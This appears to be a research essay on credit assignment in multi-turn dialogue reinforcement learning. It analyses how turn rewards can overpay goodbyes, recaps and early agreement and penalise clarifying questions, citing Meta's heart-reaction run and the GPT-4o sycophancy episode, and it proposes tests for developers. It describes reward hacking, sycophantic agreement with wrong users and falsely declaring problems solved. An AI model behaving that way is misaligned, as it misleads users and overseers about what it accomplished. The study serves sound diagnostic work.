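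The explanation then receives the 0.25 for the thanks. However, the policy can also increase its reward by prompting users for thanks. A user may answer "Is everything sorted now?" with a polite yes, and a forecaster trained on spontaneous thanks will raise its prediction too much in response.

When a language model assigns the credit, the result depends on how that model tends to rate turns, but the formula in SOTOPIA-RL favours warm goodbyes even if the labels don't. It multiplies each attribution by the conversation score, so a goodbye with an attribution of 0.4 gets a reward of 3.2 in a chat that scored 8 and 1.6 in a chat that scored 4. In the example above, if every ending had an attribution of 0.4, warm goodbyes would get 2.9 on average and other endings 1.9.

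In *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021) inferred turn rewards for a tourist-information assistant by comparing pairs of dialogues and requiring the better dialogue's rewards to add up to more. In the one conversation they print with its rewards, the goodbye gets very little. The assistant receives 0.06 for asking for the travel day, 0.13 for offering a train, 0.23 for booking it and 0.02 for saying goodbye.

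Two features of the method probably help. The automatic score mostly measures whether the assistant gave the right information, so politeness contributes little to it. The dialogues also come from ten partly trained models, which presumably wrote polite goodbyes in failed dialogues as well as successful ones, and this weakens the correlation between goodbyes and success that causes the problem. But one printed example doesn't show how often the method gets goodbyes right.

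Search agents, which are language models that look up answers in documents, are a similar case. *TRACE* (2026) gives credit to each of their turns. In one of its examples, opening the decisive document earns 5.86, and the two later turns, which only confirm the answer, earn 0.00 each. It is easier to tell when the work is done here than in a support chat, because a document either contains the answer or it doesn't.

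### When raters really do prefer a good ending

Some of the credit for endings may be deserved. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers rated a chatbot's individual turns and then the whole conversation. Ratings of later turns tended to predict the whole-conversation rating better, which the paper describes as a possible recency bias. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did.

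Neither result shows that a warm goodbye raises the score. The final suggestion often determines whether the user got what they wanted, so a sensible rater would give it extra weight. If a goodbye does raise customers' ratings, only the part of its reward that exceeds that increase is an attribution error.

### Habits a policy could learn

The simplest exploit is to say goodbye too early. Turn-by-turn optimisation ignores the useful turns that this cuts off, and if the user keeps writing, the policy can say goodbye again. Under whole-dialogue optimisation, an early goodbye lowers the total reward when good turns would have followed. But if a complaint is difficult and the remaining turns are likely to earn negative rewards, ending early still raises the expected total, so the policy would abandon the customers who most need help.

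Recaps are easier to exploit than closings, because the policy can add one to any message without ending the chat. In the logs, a recap lists what the assistant has achieved, so a turn reward model may give the list credit even when it only repeats earlier messages. A policy could also falsely declare the problem solved. Human agents mostly write "Your issue is now resolved" when it is true, and a reward model that receives only the text can't detect when it is false. Database records would make a false claim easier to detect, though they can distort credit in another way if nearly all of it goes to the last database write.

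The best evidence for any of these habits comes from Meta, which trained its assistant on users' heart-emoji reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a message will receive a heart, given up to ten turns of history. Users give hearts to about 0.1 percent of messages, often as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. It tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

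| Weight on predicted hearts | Messages with "bye" | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with about half as many follow-up questions. One response to a greeting was "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", followed by a farewell. In another conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version said goodbye every time. The reward model had the conversation history in both cases but still gave goodbyes too much reward.

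This training run produced a real exploit, but the reward was a direct reaction to one message, not a share of a conversation score. The cause is still the one described above. Users give hearts as they leave, so the reward model learned to associate hearts with leaving. Only 2.8 percent of messages contained "bye", and some of those goodbyes were appropriate. The training also used a KL penalty and two other rewards, which probably limited the damage.

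No published run seems to show a policy learning to end conversations early from a conversation-level score split across turns. Learning to add unprompted recaps also remains a prediction. The closest example is a dialogue model trained on RRD rewards, which wrote agreeable text with a lot of filler.

A policy may learn to exploit errors other than excess credit for closings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of a reward model's scores for those replies. It exploited the reward model by stacking several questions in one message and offering the patient options to choose from. It learned much the same habits when it wrote only one reply per conversation. Reward errors evidently differ a lot between reward models, so a developer has to measure them.

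### A test for closings and recaps

A developer can test for overpaid closings by editing finished conversations. For failed conversations, add a warm goodbye to the last assistant message. For successful ones, take the goodbye away. If $a$ is the message without the closing and $a + c$ is the message with it, the effect on the inferred reward is

$$\Delta_c = \hat{r}(s, a + c) - \hat{r}(s, a)$$

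Raters may prefer the version with the goodbye, so this number alone doesn't show an error. New raters need to score both versions. If the goodbye raises the inferred reward of a failed chat by 1.1 points and the rating by 0.2, the reward model overestimates the goodbye's value by 0.9 points. Much smaller errors can also matter, because under a KL penalty the odds of a habit grow exponentially with the overestimate.

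The failed conversations matter more. If removing a goodbye from a successful chat lowers its inferred reward, but adding one to a failed chat changes nothing, the model rewards goodbyes only after success, and a policy can't use them to raise its reward for a failure. If adding a goodbye raises the reward in failed chats as well, the policy can gain reward by saying goodbye whether or not the chat has succeeded.

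The developer should also test a neutral sentence of the same length, to check whether the model is just rewarding longer messages. When turn rewards are forecast differences, one version should also omit the customer's "thanks", since it may be the real source of the reward. Recaps are best tested in the middle of an unresolved chat, where a summary has little to report. The same edits can test the procedure that splits the conversation score among turns, if that score stays fixed. If the shares must sum to the score, any reward a goodbye gains must be taken from other turns.

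The test is also worth repeating during training with goodbyes and recaps from the current policy, which may use wordings that never occurred in the logs.

### Why agreeing early pays

Many conversations start with a user asking the assistant to confirm something they believe or want, such as "The warranty covers the battery, right?" The assistant can say yes or check. If most users are right, saying yes appears mostly in easy conversations and gets credit for their success, as a goodbye does.

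Suppose 80 of 100 customers are right, and the logged assistants agree with all of them. The assistants agree with 10 of the 20 customers who are wrong and correct the other 10. Conversations with customers who are right score 8. Conversations with customers who are wrong score 6 if the assistant corrects the customer and 4 if it agrees.

| Customer | Reply | Chats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agree | 80 | 8 |
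| Wrong | Agree | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 6 |

Agreement averages 7.6 points and correction averages 6. A reward model that can't distinguish customers who are right from those who are wrong will score agreement 1.6 points higher, even though correcting a wrong customer is worth 2 points more than agreeing. This error is harder to fix than the one with goodbyes, because the history often shows whether a problem has been solved, but whether the warranty covers the battery may depend on a document that the turn reward model never receives.

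Agreement also pleases the user immediately, while the harm from a false yes comes later. When each turn's reward is the change in the forecast, the user's relief raises the reward for agreeing. If the assistant looks up the warranty three turns later and retracts its answer, the forecast falls at that turn. Whole-dialogue optimisation subtracts that fall from the return of the original yes. Turn-by-turn optimisation penalises only the message that corrected the mistake, so the policy learns to agree and not to check.

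A labelling model that reads the whole conversation could give the false yes a low reward. But a turn reward model trained on such labels would average that low reward with the rewards for correct yeses, which are eight times as common here.

Sometimes the user discovers the mistake after leaving a rating, for example when a repair shop refuses to replace the battery. Training directly on the conversation score would then also reward the assistant's incorrect yes. Dividing the score better among the turns wouldn't help, because the score is too high before it is redistributed.

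There is some evidence that models trained to agree with users who are right also learn to agree with users who are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains a model on examples in which users give correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems and the responses confirm them. The trained model also confirms wrong answers, which replicates a 2025 finding by Azarbal and colleagues. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but its training examples, like the warranty data, included too few cases in which agreeing was a mistake.

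### Training on immediate reactions

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery by a language model. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and its other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

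Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

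This case is only an analogy for inferred turn rewards, because users rated messages directly and there was no conversation score to split. OpenAI also hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The case does show that a reward for pleasing users can pass tests that also measure whether users are pleased.

*EIBench* (2026) proposes a turn reward for emotional conversations that has a similar weakness. A simulator updates the user's mood after every reply, and the turn reward credits replies that make the user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of how the conversation ends. On its own, this reward would give a false reassurance as much credit as an honest one with the same immediate effect. The method also rewards the final outcome, which could offset some of this.

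LUSTER, a system that helps users find and book trains, hotels and restaurants, comes closer to a controlled test. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled six replies to the same dialogue history. A user simulator answered each reply, and the reply's reward was +1, 0 or −1 depending on the emotion in that answer. The researchers then normalised the rewards across the six replies. Because all six shared a history, a reply couldn't get credit only for appearing in an easy conversation. A second reward, for completing the user's task, was based on critics that estimate the outcome of the whole dialogue. The table gives results from 3,000 simulated dialogues for each version. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion on the same scale from −1 to +1.

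| Training | Llama, success | Llama, sentiment | Phi, success | Phi, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the Llama model, the emotion reward made the simulated user happier but lowered task success. The rate of missing or invented details also rose, from 1.50 to 2.19 percent. Feng and colleagues suggest that some replies pleased the simulated user despite containing wrong or incomplete information. With the Phi model, these errors also rose but task success improved slightly, so pleasing the user immediately does not always reduce task success. The success reward prevented the drop in task success with Llama.

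In conversations with paid human testers, the full system also produced more warm closings than a basic version, in 22.2 percent of 99 conversations compared with 10.2 percent of 98. The share of conversations with a satisfied user rose from 54.1 to 69.7 percent, which could explain part of the increase, but a proportional rise would have brought closings to only about 13 percent. The basic version had neither emotion modelling nor reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that the rewards caused the extra closings. The full system also doesn't seem to have been trying to end chats early, since the share of conversations with clarifying questions rose from 53.1 to 72.7 percent. Some of those questions were unnecessary, such as a request for a travel day after a user wrote "ok cool thanks!"

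### Early and late agreement

Tests over several turns suggest that models often give in late. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user who keeps pressing for a particular answer. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and another language model judges whether the assistant gave in without good reason. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, eight current models failed between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply.

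These rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues made two versions of each scenario and preferred one on which a DeepSeek model had failed. The timing also partly reflects the design, which gives the user more chances to push as the conversation goes on. But the results are a reason not to treat early agreement as the main form of sycophancy. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that models give in too easily even in single exchanges, and more so as a conversation continues.

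Neither study directly tests whether inferred turn rewards cause early agreement, because both evaluate finished models whose training combined many kinds of reward. A cleaner experiment would train the same model once with sparse rewards and once with inferred turn rewards, then compare when each version starts to agree. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) offers two suitable measurements, which it applies to 500 five-turn conversations: the first turn at which a model abandons the expected position, and how often it changes sides. If inferred turn rewards give early agreement too much credit, the first change should move towards the start of the conversation during training.

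### A test with right and wrong users

A developer can also test the turn reward model directly by writing pairs of conversations in which the user makes the same claim in the same words, but an earlier fact makes it true in one and false in the other. In the warranty example, the customer could paste in terms that either include or exclude the battery. The developer then uses the model to score an agreeing reply and a disagreeing reply in both conversations. The rewards in this example are invented.

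| User | Agree | Disagree | Gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

The gain from agreeing should be positive when the user is right and negative when the user is wrong. Here it falls only from 0.5 to 0.3, so the pasted terms have a small effect, but the model still rewards the policy for confirming a false claim. If the developer deletes the terms from both histories, the two conversations become identical and receive the same rewards. The gain that remains shows how much extra reward the model gives to agreement when the conversation doesn't show who is right.

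All four replies need to be equally warm, or the test will measure tone. A correction can acknowledge that a broken battery is annoying and still say that the warranty excludes it. FIGS scores sycophancy separately from failures to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but the other failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent in the scenarios that tested for them. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this problem in the four models that received it, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

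Cases in which the user is right matter just as much. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the internal components that support deference to users also help models revise their answers in response to other information. Penalising all agreement could therefore make a policy less likely to correct its answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests models with memory on correct users, incorrect users and incorrect users who accept a correction. It also measures how often accurate stored information moves a model from a wrong answer to the right one.

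*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines two rates that a developer can track together in the trained policy. *Unsupported yielding* is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects without new information. *Rational updating* is how often it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. If both rise during training, the policy is becoming more agreeable rather than better at judging who is right. FIGS is poor at detecting the opposite problem, a failure to update on evidence, because none of the eight models ever broke its rule about updating.

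## Clarifying questions and lookups that are penalised

Clarifying questions and lookups can receive low or negative turn rewards even when they raise the chance of success. An assistant that asks for an order number or looks up a booking before it replies hasn't given the customer anything yet, and it does these things most often when the request is difficult. Closings and agreement, by contrast, tend to earn too much because they accompany success.

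### The cost comes first

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data already discourages questions. Annotators compare possible next messages without knowing what would follow, so a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code at once, wrongly assuming that the user wants common words removed. The other asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code. A reward for task success alone gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution.

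In principle, a conversation-level score doesn't penalise a clarifying question for its delayed benefit, because the score is given after the question has helped. But when the score is split into turn rewards, the benefit may be credited to a later turn. If each turn is then optimised separately, that later reward does nothing to encourage the question. This is how the policy learned to guess an address instead of asking for it.

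### Hard requests attract questions

Suppose a company logs 800 easy requests and 200 hard ones. Its assistants ask a clarifying question on 10 percent of the easy requests and 80 percent of the hard ones.

| Requests | Number with a question | Success with a question | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 80 | 92% | 90% |
| 200 hard | 160 | 50% | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 240 | 64% | 87% |

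Asking a clarifying question helps by 2 points on easy requests and by 20 on hard ones. In the pooled data, asking looks 23 points worse than answering directly, because two-thirds of the questions concern hard requests and 95 percent of the direct answers concern easy ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Redistributing conversation scores without accounting for difficulty reproduces the reversal in the turn rewards. If success counts as 1 and each turn receives the whole conversation's score, questions receive 0.64 on average and direct answers 0.87. A forecaster that can't estimate the request's difficulty starts at the overall success rate of 81 percent, then falls to 64 percent after a question or rises to 87 percent after a direct answer. The question's reward then mostly reflects how hard the request was. With equal attributions of 0.5, the SOTOPIA-RL formula would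 also give questions less than direct answers, 0.32 compared with 0.43.

There seems to be no published measurement of whether a policy asks fewer questions after training on a redistributed conversation score, so this penalty remains a prediction. The closest evidence is that follow-up questions dropped when Meta trained a model on predicted heart reactions.

### When the history is enough

A turn reward model that receives the history can compare hard requests with other hard requests and so recover the true gains of 2 and 20 points, but only if the history reveals the difficulty and the logs contain both kinds of reply to similar requests. Only 40 of the hard requests in the example got a direct answer, so even a perfect model would estimate the success rate of direct answers to hard requests with a standard error of about 7 points.

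Even if the model recognises some of the hard requests, asking can still look harmful among the requests that seem easy. Suppose the model recognises half of the hard requests and mistakes the other 100 for easy ones. Among the 900 requests that look easy, success is 71 percent with a question and 88 percent without, although asking raises success in this group by 4 points on average. The model would have to recognise more than 97 percent of the hard requests before asking stopped looking harmful among the seemingly easy ones. Under the KL formula given earlier, with $\beta = 0.05$, the 17-point gap would cut the share of seemingly easy requests on which the policy asks from 18 percent to less than 1 percent.

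Sometimes the conversation history contains no sign that a request is hard. A human agent may ask a question because of a warning on the customer's account that never enters the transcript. Two requests can then have identical text, and the agent's question is the only evidence of which one is hard. Adding the account record to the reward model's input would help, but adding more transcripts wouldn't. The developer can also randomise whether the assistant asks a question on a small share of requests. Within that share, easy and hard requests are equally likely to get a question, so comparing requests with and without one is fair even if nobody knows which were hard.

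### Turn penalties and slot bonuses

Developers of older task-oriented systems penalised questions deliberately. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) trained an assistant to book cinema tickets. It received 15 points for success and none for failure, and lost 1 point for every turn, with a limit of 15 turns. If later rewards are not discounted, a question that takes one turn is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 1/15, or about 7 percentage points. With these rewards, the assistant in the example with 1,000 requests should ask about the hard ones and answer the easy ones directly.

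This penalty reflects a real burden on the user, and the total reward still includes the final outcome, so it isn't an attribution error. The penalty does harm when it is too large, or when training treats each turn separately and leaves out the later benefit of the question or lookup.

The version of the assistant with the shortest successful dialogues handled easy bookings well but failed on harder ones. Versions that had first learned from human corrections had slightly longer dialogues and succeeded more often. All of them trained under the same penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the failures. The average length of successful dialogues also falls when long, difficult ones fail, because they are no longer counted. A developer who sees conversations getting shorter should therefore check whether hard requests still succeed before calling it an improvement.

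Some developers have rewarded questions instead. A task-oriented assistant has to fill *slots*, such as the destination and day of a train journey. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) designed a reward for a travel assistant that could include a bonus each time it requested a slot for the first time. They trained each turn on its own reward. Their data has 39 slots, so a policy could collect many bonuses before offering the user anything.

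That fault is also only a prediction, because tuning removed the bonus for new requests. Tseng and colleagues tried values between −5 and 5, and their best models used a reward of 0 for a new request and −1 for a repeated one. Repetition was a real problem before reinforcement learning, when the assistant asked one simulated user nine times what time they wanted to leave. This was partly because the simulated user never gave a suitable answer.

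*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives each clarifying question an explicit penalty $\alpha$. If a question raises expected accuracy by $\delta$, asking it earns more reward than answering directly when $\delta > \alpha$. A developer can then set $\alpha$ according to how much an extra question bothers users.

### Lookups in an airline benchmark

The most detailed published case of penalised information-gathering comes from airline customer service. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on Tau-Bench, a benchmark in which the assistant talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to search for flights and change bookings. A conversation succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers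 designed the turn rewards by hand, so their study is evidence about how training uses turn rewards, not about errors in dividing a conversation's score among its turns.

The training algorithm runs each task four times. At each turn position, it normalises the turn rewards across the four conversations, much as GRPO does for whole outputs. The combined advantage of turn $k$ in conversation $i$ adds up the turn advantages $A^I$ from that turn onwards and the advantage of the outcome, $A^O$:

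$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_i$$

A turn with a positive reward can still get a negative advantage here. Suppose the policy makes a lookup at turn 3 in three of the four conversations, for a reward of 0.3 each, and in the fourth it already makes the correct change to the booking, for a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.475, and each lookup gets a turn advantage of about −0.58. The table shows the averages that Modecrua and colleagues report.

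| Kind of turn | Reward | Turn advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Partly correct call | 0.5 to 0.99 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Lookup | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | +0.03 | −1.45 |
| Error | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Lookups had a turn advantage of +0.05, but the outcome lowered this to −0.65, so the update discouraged lookups that the tasks required. Modecrua and colleagues explain that in failed conversations, an outcome advantage of about −0.87 outweighs the small bonus. They also found lookups almost equally often in successes and failures (50.1 and 50.0 percent). Successes should therefore encourage lookups about as much as failures discourage them, so the −0.65 probably describes failed conversations better than training as a whole.

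The larger model, with about 30 billion parameters, passed 58 percent of 200 test conversations before reinforcement learning, 54 percent after training with these dense rewards, and 68 percent after training with only the sparse outcome reward. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5 percent of the 14-point gap between the dense and sparse runs, or 0.7 points, to the misaligned advantages that suppressed lookups. They attribute about 70 percent to the dense run's lower learning rate and the remaining 25 percent to how the training signal was spread over the turns. Correct or partly correct tool calls received 86 percent of the signal in the sparse run, compared with 48 percent in the dense run.

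These shares are rough estimates because the two runs differed in reward, learning rate and length. The sparse run took 60 training steps and the dense run took 187. A run with ordinary GRPO and sparse rewards also ended at 54 percent, after 480 steps, so dense rewards weren't necessary for a result this poor.

### Setting rewards by their correlation with success

Modecrua and colleagues call their remedy Iterative Reward Calibration. The developer collects conversations from the current policy, sorts the turns into types and measures how strongly the presence of each type correlates with success. Each type's reward is proportional to its correlation, or zero if the correlation is weak. The developer then computes the advantages and repeats the procedure until each has the intended sign, which took two or three rounds.

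In nearly 6,000 conversations, lookups hardly distinguished successes from failures, so Modecrua and colleagues lowered their reward from 0.3 to 0. They also lowered the reward for other changes to the database from 0.1 to −0.1 and changed the advantage formula. Each turn's credit became its own reward plus the later rewards and the outcome, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. They then added the outcome advantage with a weight of only 0.3. The discount reduces an early lookup's blame for a failure and its credit for a success by the same proportion. Twenty turns before the end, only 12 percent of the outcome remains in the discounted part.

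| Training | 30B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Sparse reward | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Original dense rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Recalibrated dense rewards | 69.5% | 59.1% to 68.0% |

Recalibration appears to repair most of the damage from the original dense rewards, since the new advantage formula alone raised the larger model only from 54.0 to 56.5 percent. It is much less clear whether recalibrated rewards beat sparse ones, because the difference between 69.5 and 68.0 percent is three conversations out of 200.

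Results on the smaller model were mixed. The first recalibrated version scored between 59.1 and 66.7 percent. A version with a higher learning rate scored 62.0, below the model's score before any reinforcement learning. A third, which also compared tool calls more carefully and used a different prompt, reached 68.0. The paper reports 66.7 for this model in its main results. All these versions were tested on the same 50 tasks, so picking the best one overstates the improvement.

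The method could also penalise clarifying questions because it pools conversations about different tasks before measuring the correlation with success. In the example with 1,000 requests, asking and succeeding have a correlation of −0.25, so calibration would give questions a negative reward even though they help in both groups. Measuring the correlation within each task would avoid this with little extra work, because the algorithm already runs every task four times.

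A reward of zero for lookups seems reasonable. The policy can still learn to make them, because the reward for a correct booking change also credits the lookup that made it possible. In one example, a trained model made four lookups before its first booking change.

### Rewards from simulated future turns

Another approach, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to have a simulated user answer the clarifying question and then have the assistant answer the original request. They repeat this for several users who meant different things by the same request, and they prefer the reply that gives the most users the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, they prefer the direct answer, which acts as a small penalty for the extra turn.

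The test used short factual questions and models that always ask for clarification first. The scores are F1, which measures how well the system's answers match the expected ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Adding a reward for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Adding a reward for the answer after clarification | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

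Judging a clarifying question by its result improved all three models, but judging the question alone made Llama 3 slightly worse. Teaching a model when to ask was harder. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so on 56 to 61 percent of requests and scored only 24.3 to 29.1. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human ambiguity labels 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices at the same rate. Its choices were a better guide to when its direct answer would be correct.

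Wu and colleagues extend the idea to longer conversations. The reward for a reply is the average score of simulated conversations that continue from it:

$$\text{MR}(a_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[R(s_t, a_t, \text{future})\right]$$

This reward estimates $q(s,a)$, which a single transcript cannot provide. It includes the later benefit of asking a question. It removes the confounding by difficulty because the competing replies all start from the same history. In the word-splitting example, it strongly favoured the reply that asked a question.

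To limit computation, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations per reply, each with at most two further turns, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. The score combined task success, a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and a penalty for length. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on three tasks and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

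| Task | Base model | Prompted to ask | Future-turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents, similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on coding was then tested on a separate set of questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent for the base model, and on 27.7 percent of the clear ones, up from 9.6 percent. If 22 percent of the questions are ambiguous, as in this dataset generally, the trained model would ask for clarification about three times as often as the base model, and about two-thirds of both models' clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

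Needless questions don't necessarily annoy people. In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and the work took 10.4 percent less time with the trained model than with the base model. However, each participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether the questions would drive away users who are free to leave. Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

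### What the simulated future depends on

Future-turn rewards are only as accurate as the simulated users. Wu and colleagues instruct their simulated users to start with vague requests and give details when asked. Questions are more useful with such users than with people who explain themselves fully at the start or ignore questions.

The simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' experiments know the correct answer to the question they ask, which real people asking a factual question usually don't. The researchers discard replies that contain the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. Such hints probably explain part of the gain on unambiguous questions, where Llama 3 scored 42.9 after asking for clarification and 31.2 when it answered directly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter simulator, which replies "irrelevant" unless the assistant's question matches a reference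 question. That prevents vague questions from getting useful replies, but it could also penalise a good question that is missing from the reference set.

The scoring of the simulated conversation can also favour questions. Under Wu and colleagues' instructions for judging interactivity, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets the top rating, so asking can earn reward even when the answers don't improve the result. A two-turn window disfavours questions whose benefit comes later, such as one about a document's intended readers that only matters in the final draft.

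Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid the judge by measuring how much the user's reply helps a fixed language model predict the correct answer $y^*$. If $h_t$ is the conversation including the user's reply $u_t$, the question's information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

where the second term uses the same conversation with that reply removed. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is about 1.1, and a weight of 0.3 turns this into a reward of 0.33. The fixed model doesn't change during training, so the policy can't increase the reward by altering its own predictions.

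This reward applies only when the policy asks a question, so it can't teach a policy that never asks questions to start asking them. Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which gives 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. When they removed the second reward, the policy asked about far fewer ambiguous requests.

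After imitation training, a 7-billion-parameter model never asked clarifying questions. With both rewards, it asked them on 87.3 percent of ambiguous requests about financial tables, and its F1 rose from 0.581 to 0.795. It also asked on 26.0 percent of clear requests, despite the penalty. Only 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of its questions were unnecessary. The method also needs training data with correct answers and ambiguity labels, which ordinary support chats rarely have.

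## Dialogue models trained on session ratings split among turns

Two studies come closest to directly testing inferred turn rewards in conversation. Lee and colleagues published the first in 2024, and *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reused their data and most of their setup a year later. Both trained a dialogue model on shares of a real conversation rating. In both, people preferred the untrained model to the one trained on rewards from RRD alone, the least-squares method that fits random subsets of turns. Adding data on listeners' facial reactions, or having a language model divide the rating, removed most of this disadvantage.

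### How the studies worked

More than three-quarters of the CANDOR ratings are above 70 out of 100, so the data contain few conversations that went badly. A rating of 75 spread over 160 turns is about 0.47 points per turn.

Lee and colleagues fitted their reward models to 500 conversations. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) also published the study at a language-processing conference under the title *Global Reward to Local Rewards*. Their method, GELI, combines the rating (global explicit feedback) with the listener's facial reactions (local implicit feedback). It minimises

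$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GE}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LI}}$$

The first term is RRD's error in reproducing the rating. The second is the squared difference between a turn's reward and a label that is 1 if the listener looked happy in response and 0 otherwise. An image classifier produced the labels from the video. Lee and colleagues call the second term reward shaping and cite Ng and colleagues, but the labels aren't differences in a potential, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply. A policy trained on GELI rewards can raise its reward by writing whatever the reward model associates with happy faces.

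In the 2025 study, o3-mini split each session's rating among its turns. The text-only version is called LLM-GELI, and a multimodal version adds descriptions of the listener's voice and face to the transcript. The small reward model was trained on 360 conversations.

Both studies trained the policy, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in the same way. The model received part of a logged conversation in which one of the two human speakers was relabelled as the AI. It generated that speaker's next message and received the turn reward for that message alone, an approach called turn-by-turn optimisation. Each method had a single training run. The 2025 researchers kept Llama 2, a model from 2023, because the training data of newer models may include CANDOR.

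Crowd workers then read a conversation history with several possible next messages and marked all those that met a given criterion. The 2024 study showed them six messages: one from the real speaker, one from the untrained model and four from models trained on different rewards (RRD, happy faces, the message's own sentiment, and GELI). The 2025 study added its two new models and a question about fluency.

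### Worse than no training

The table shows the percentage of messages that met each criterion.

| Source of the message | Would use again, 2024 | Makes sense, 2024 | Connection, 2025 | Would use again, 2025 | Fluent, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | 17.3 | 85.3 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 79.0 |
| Untrained Llama 2 | 28.0 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 16.3 | 92.3 |
| RRD | 11.3 | 69.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 69.3 |
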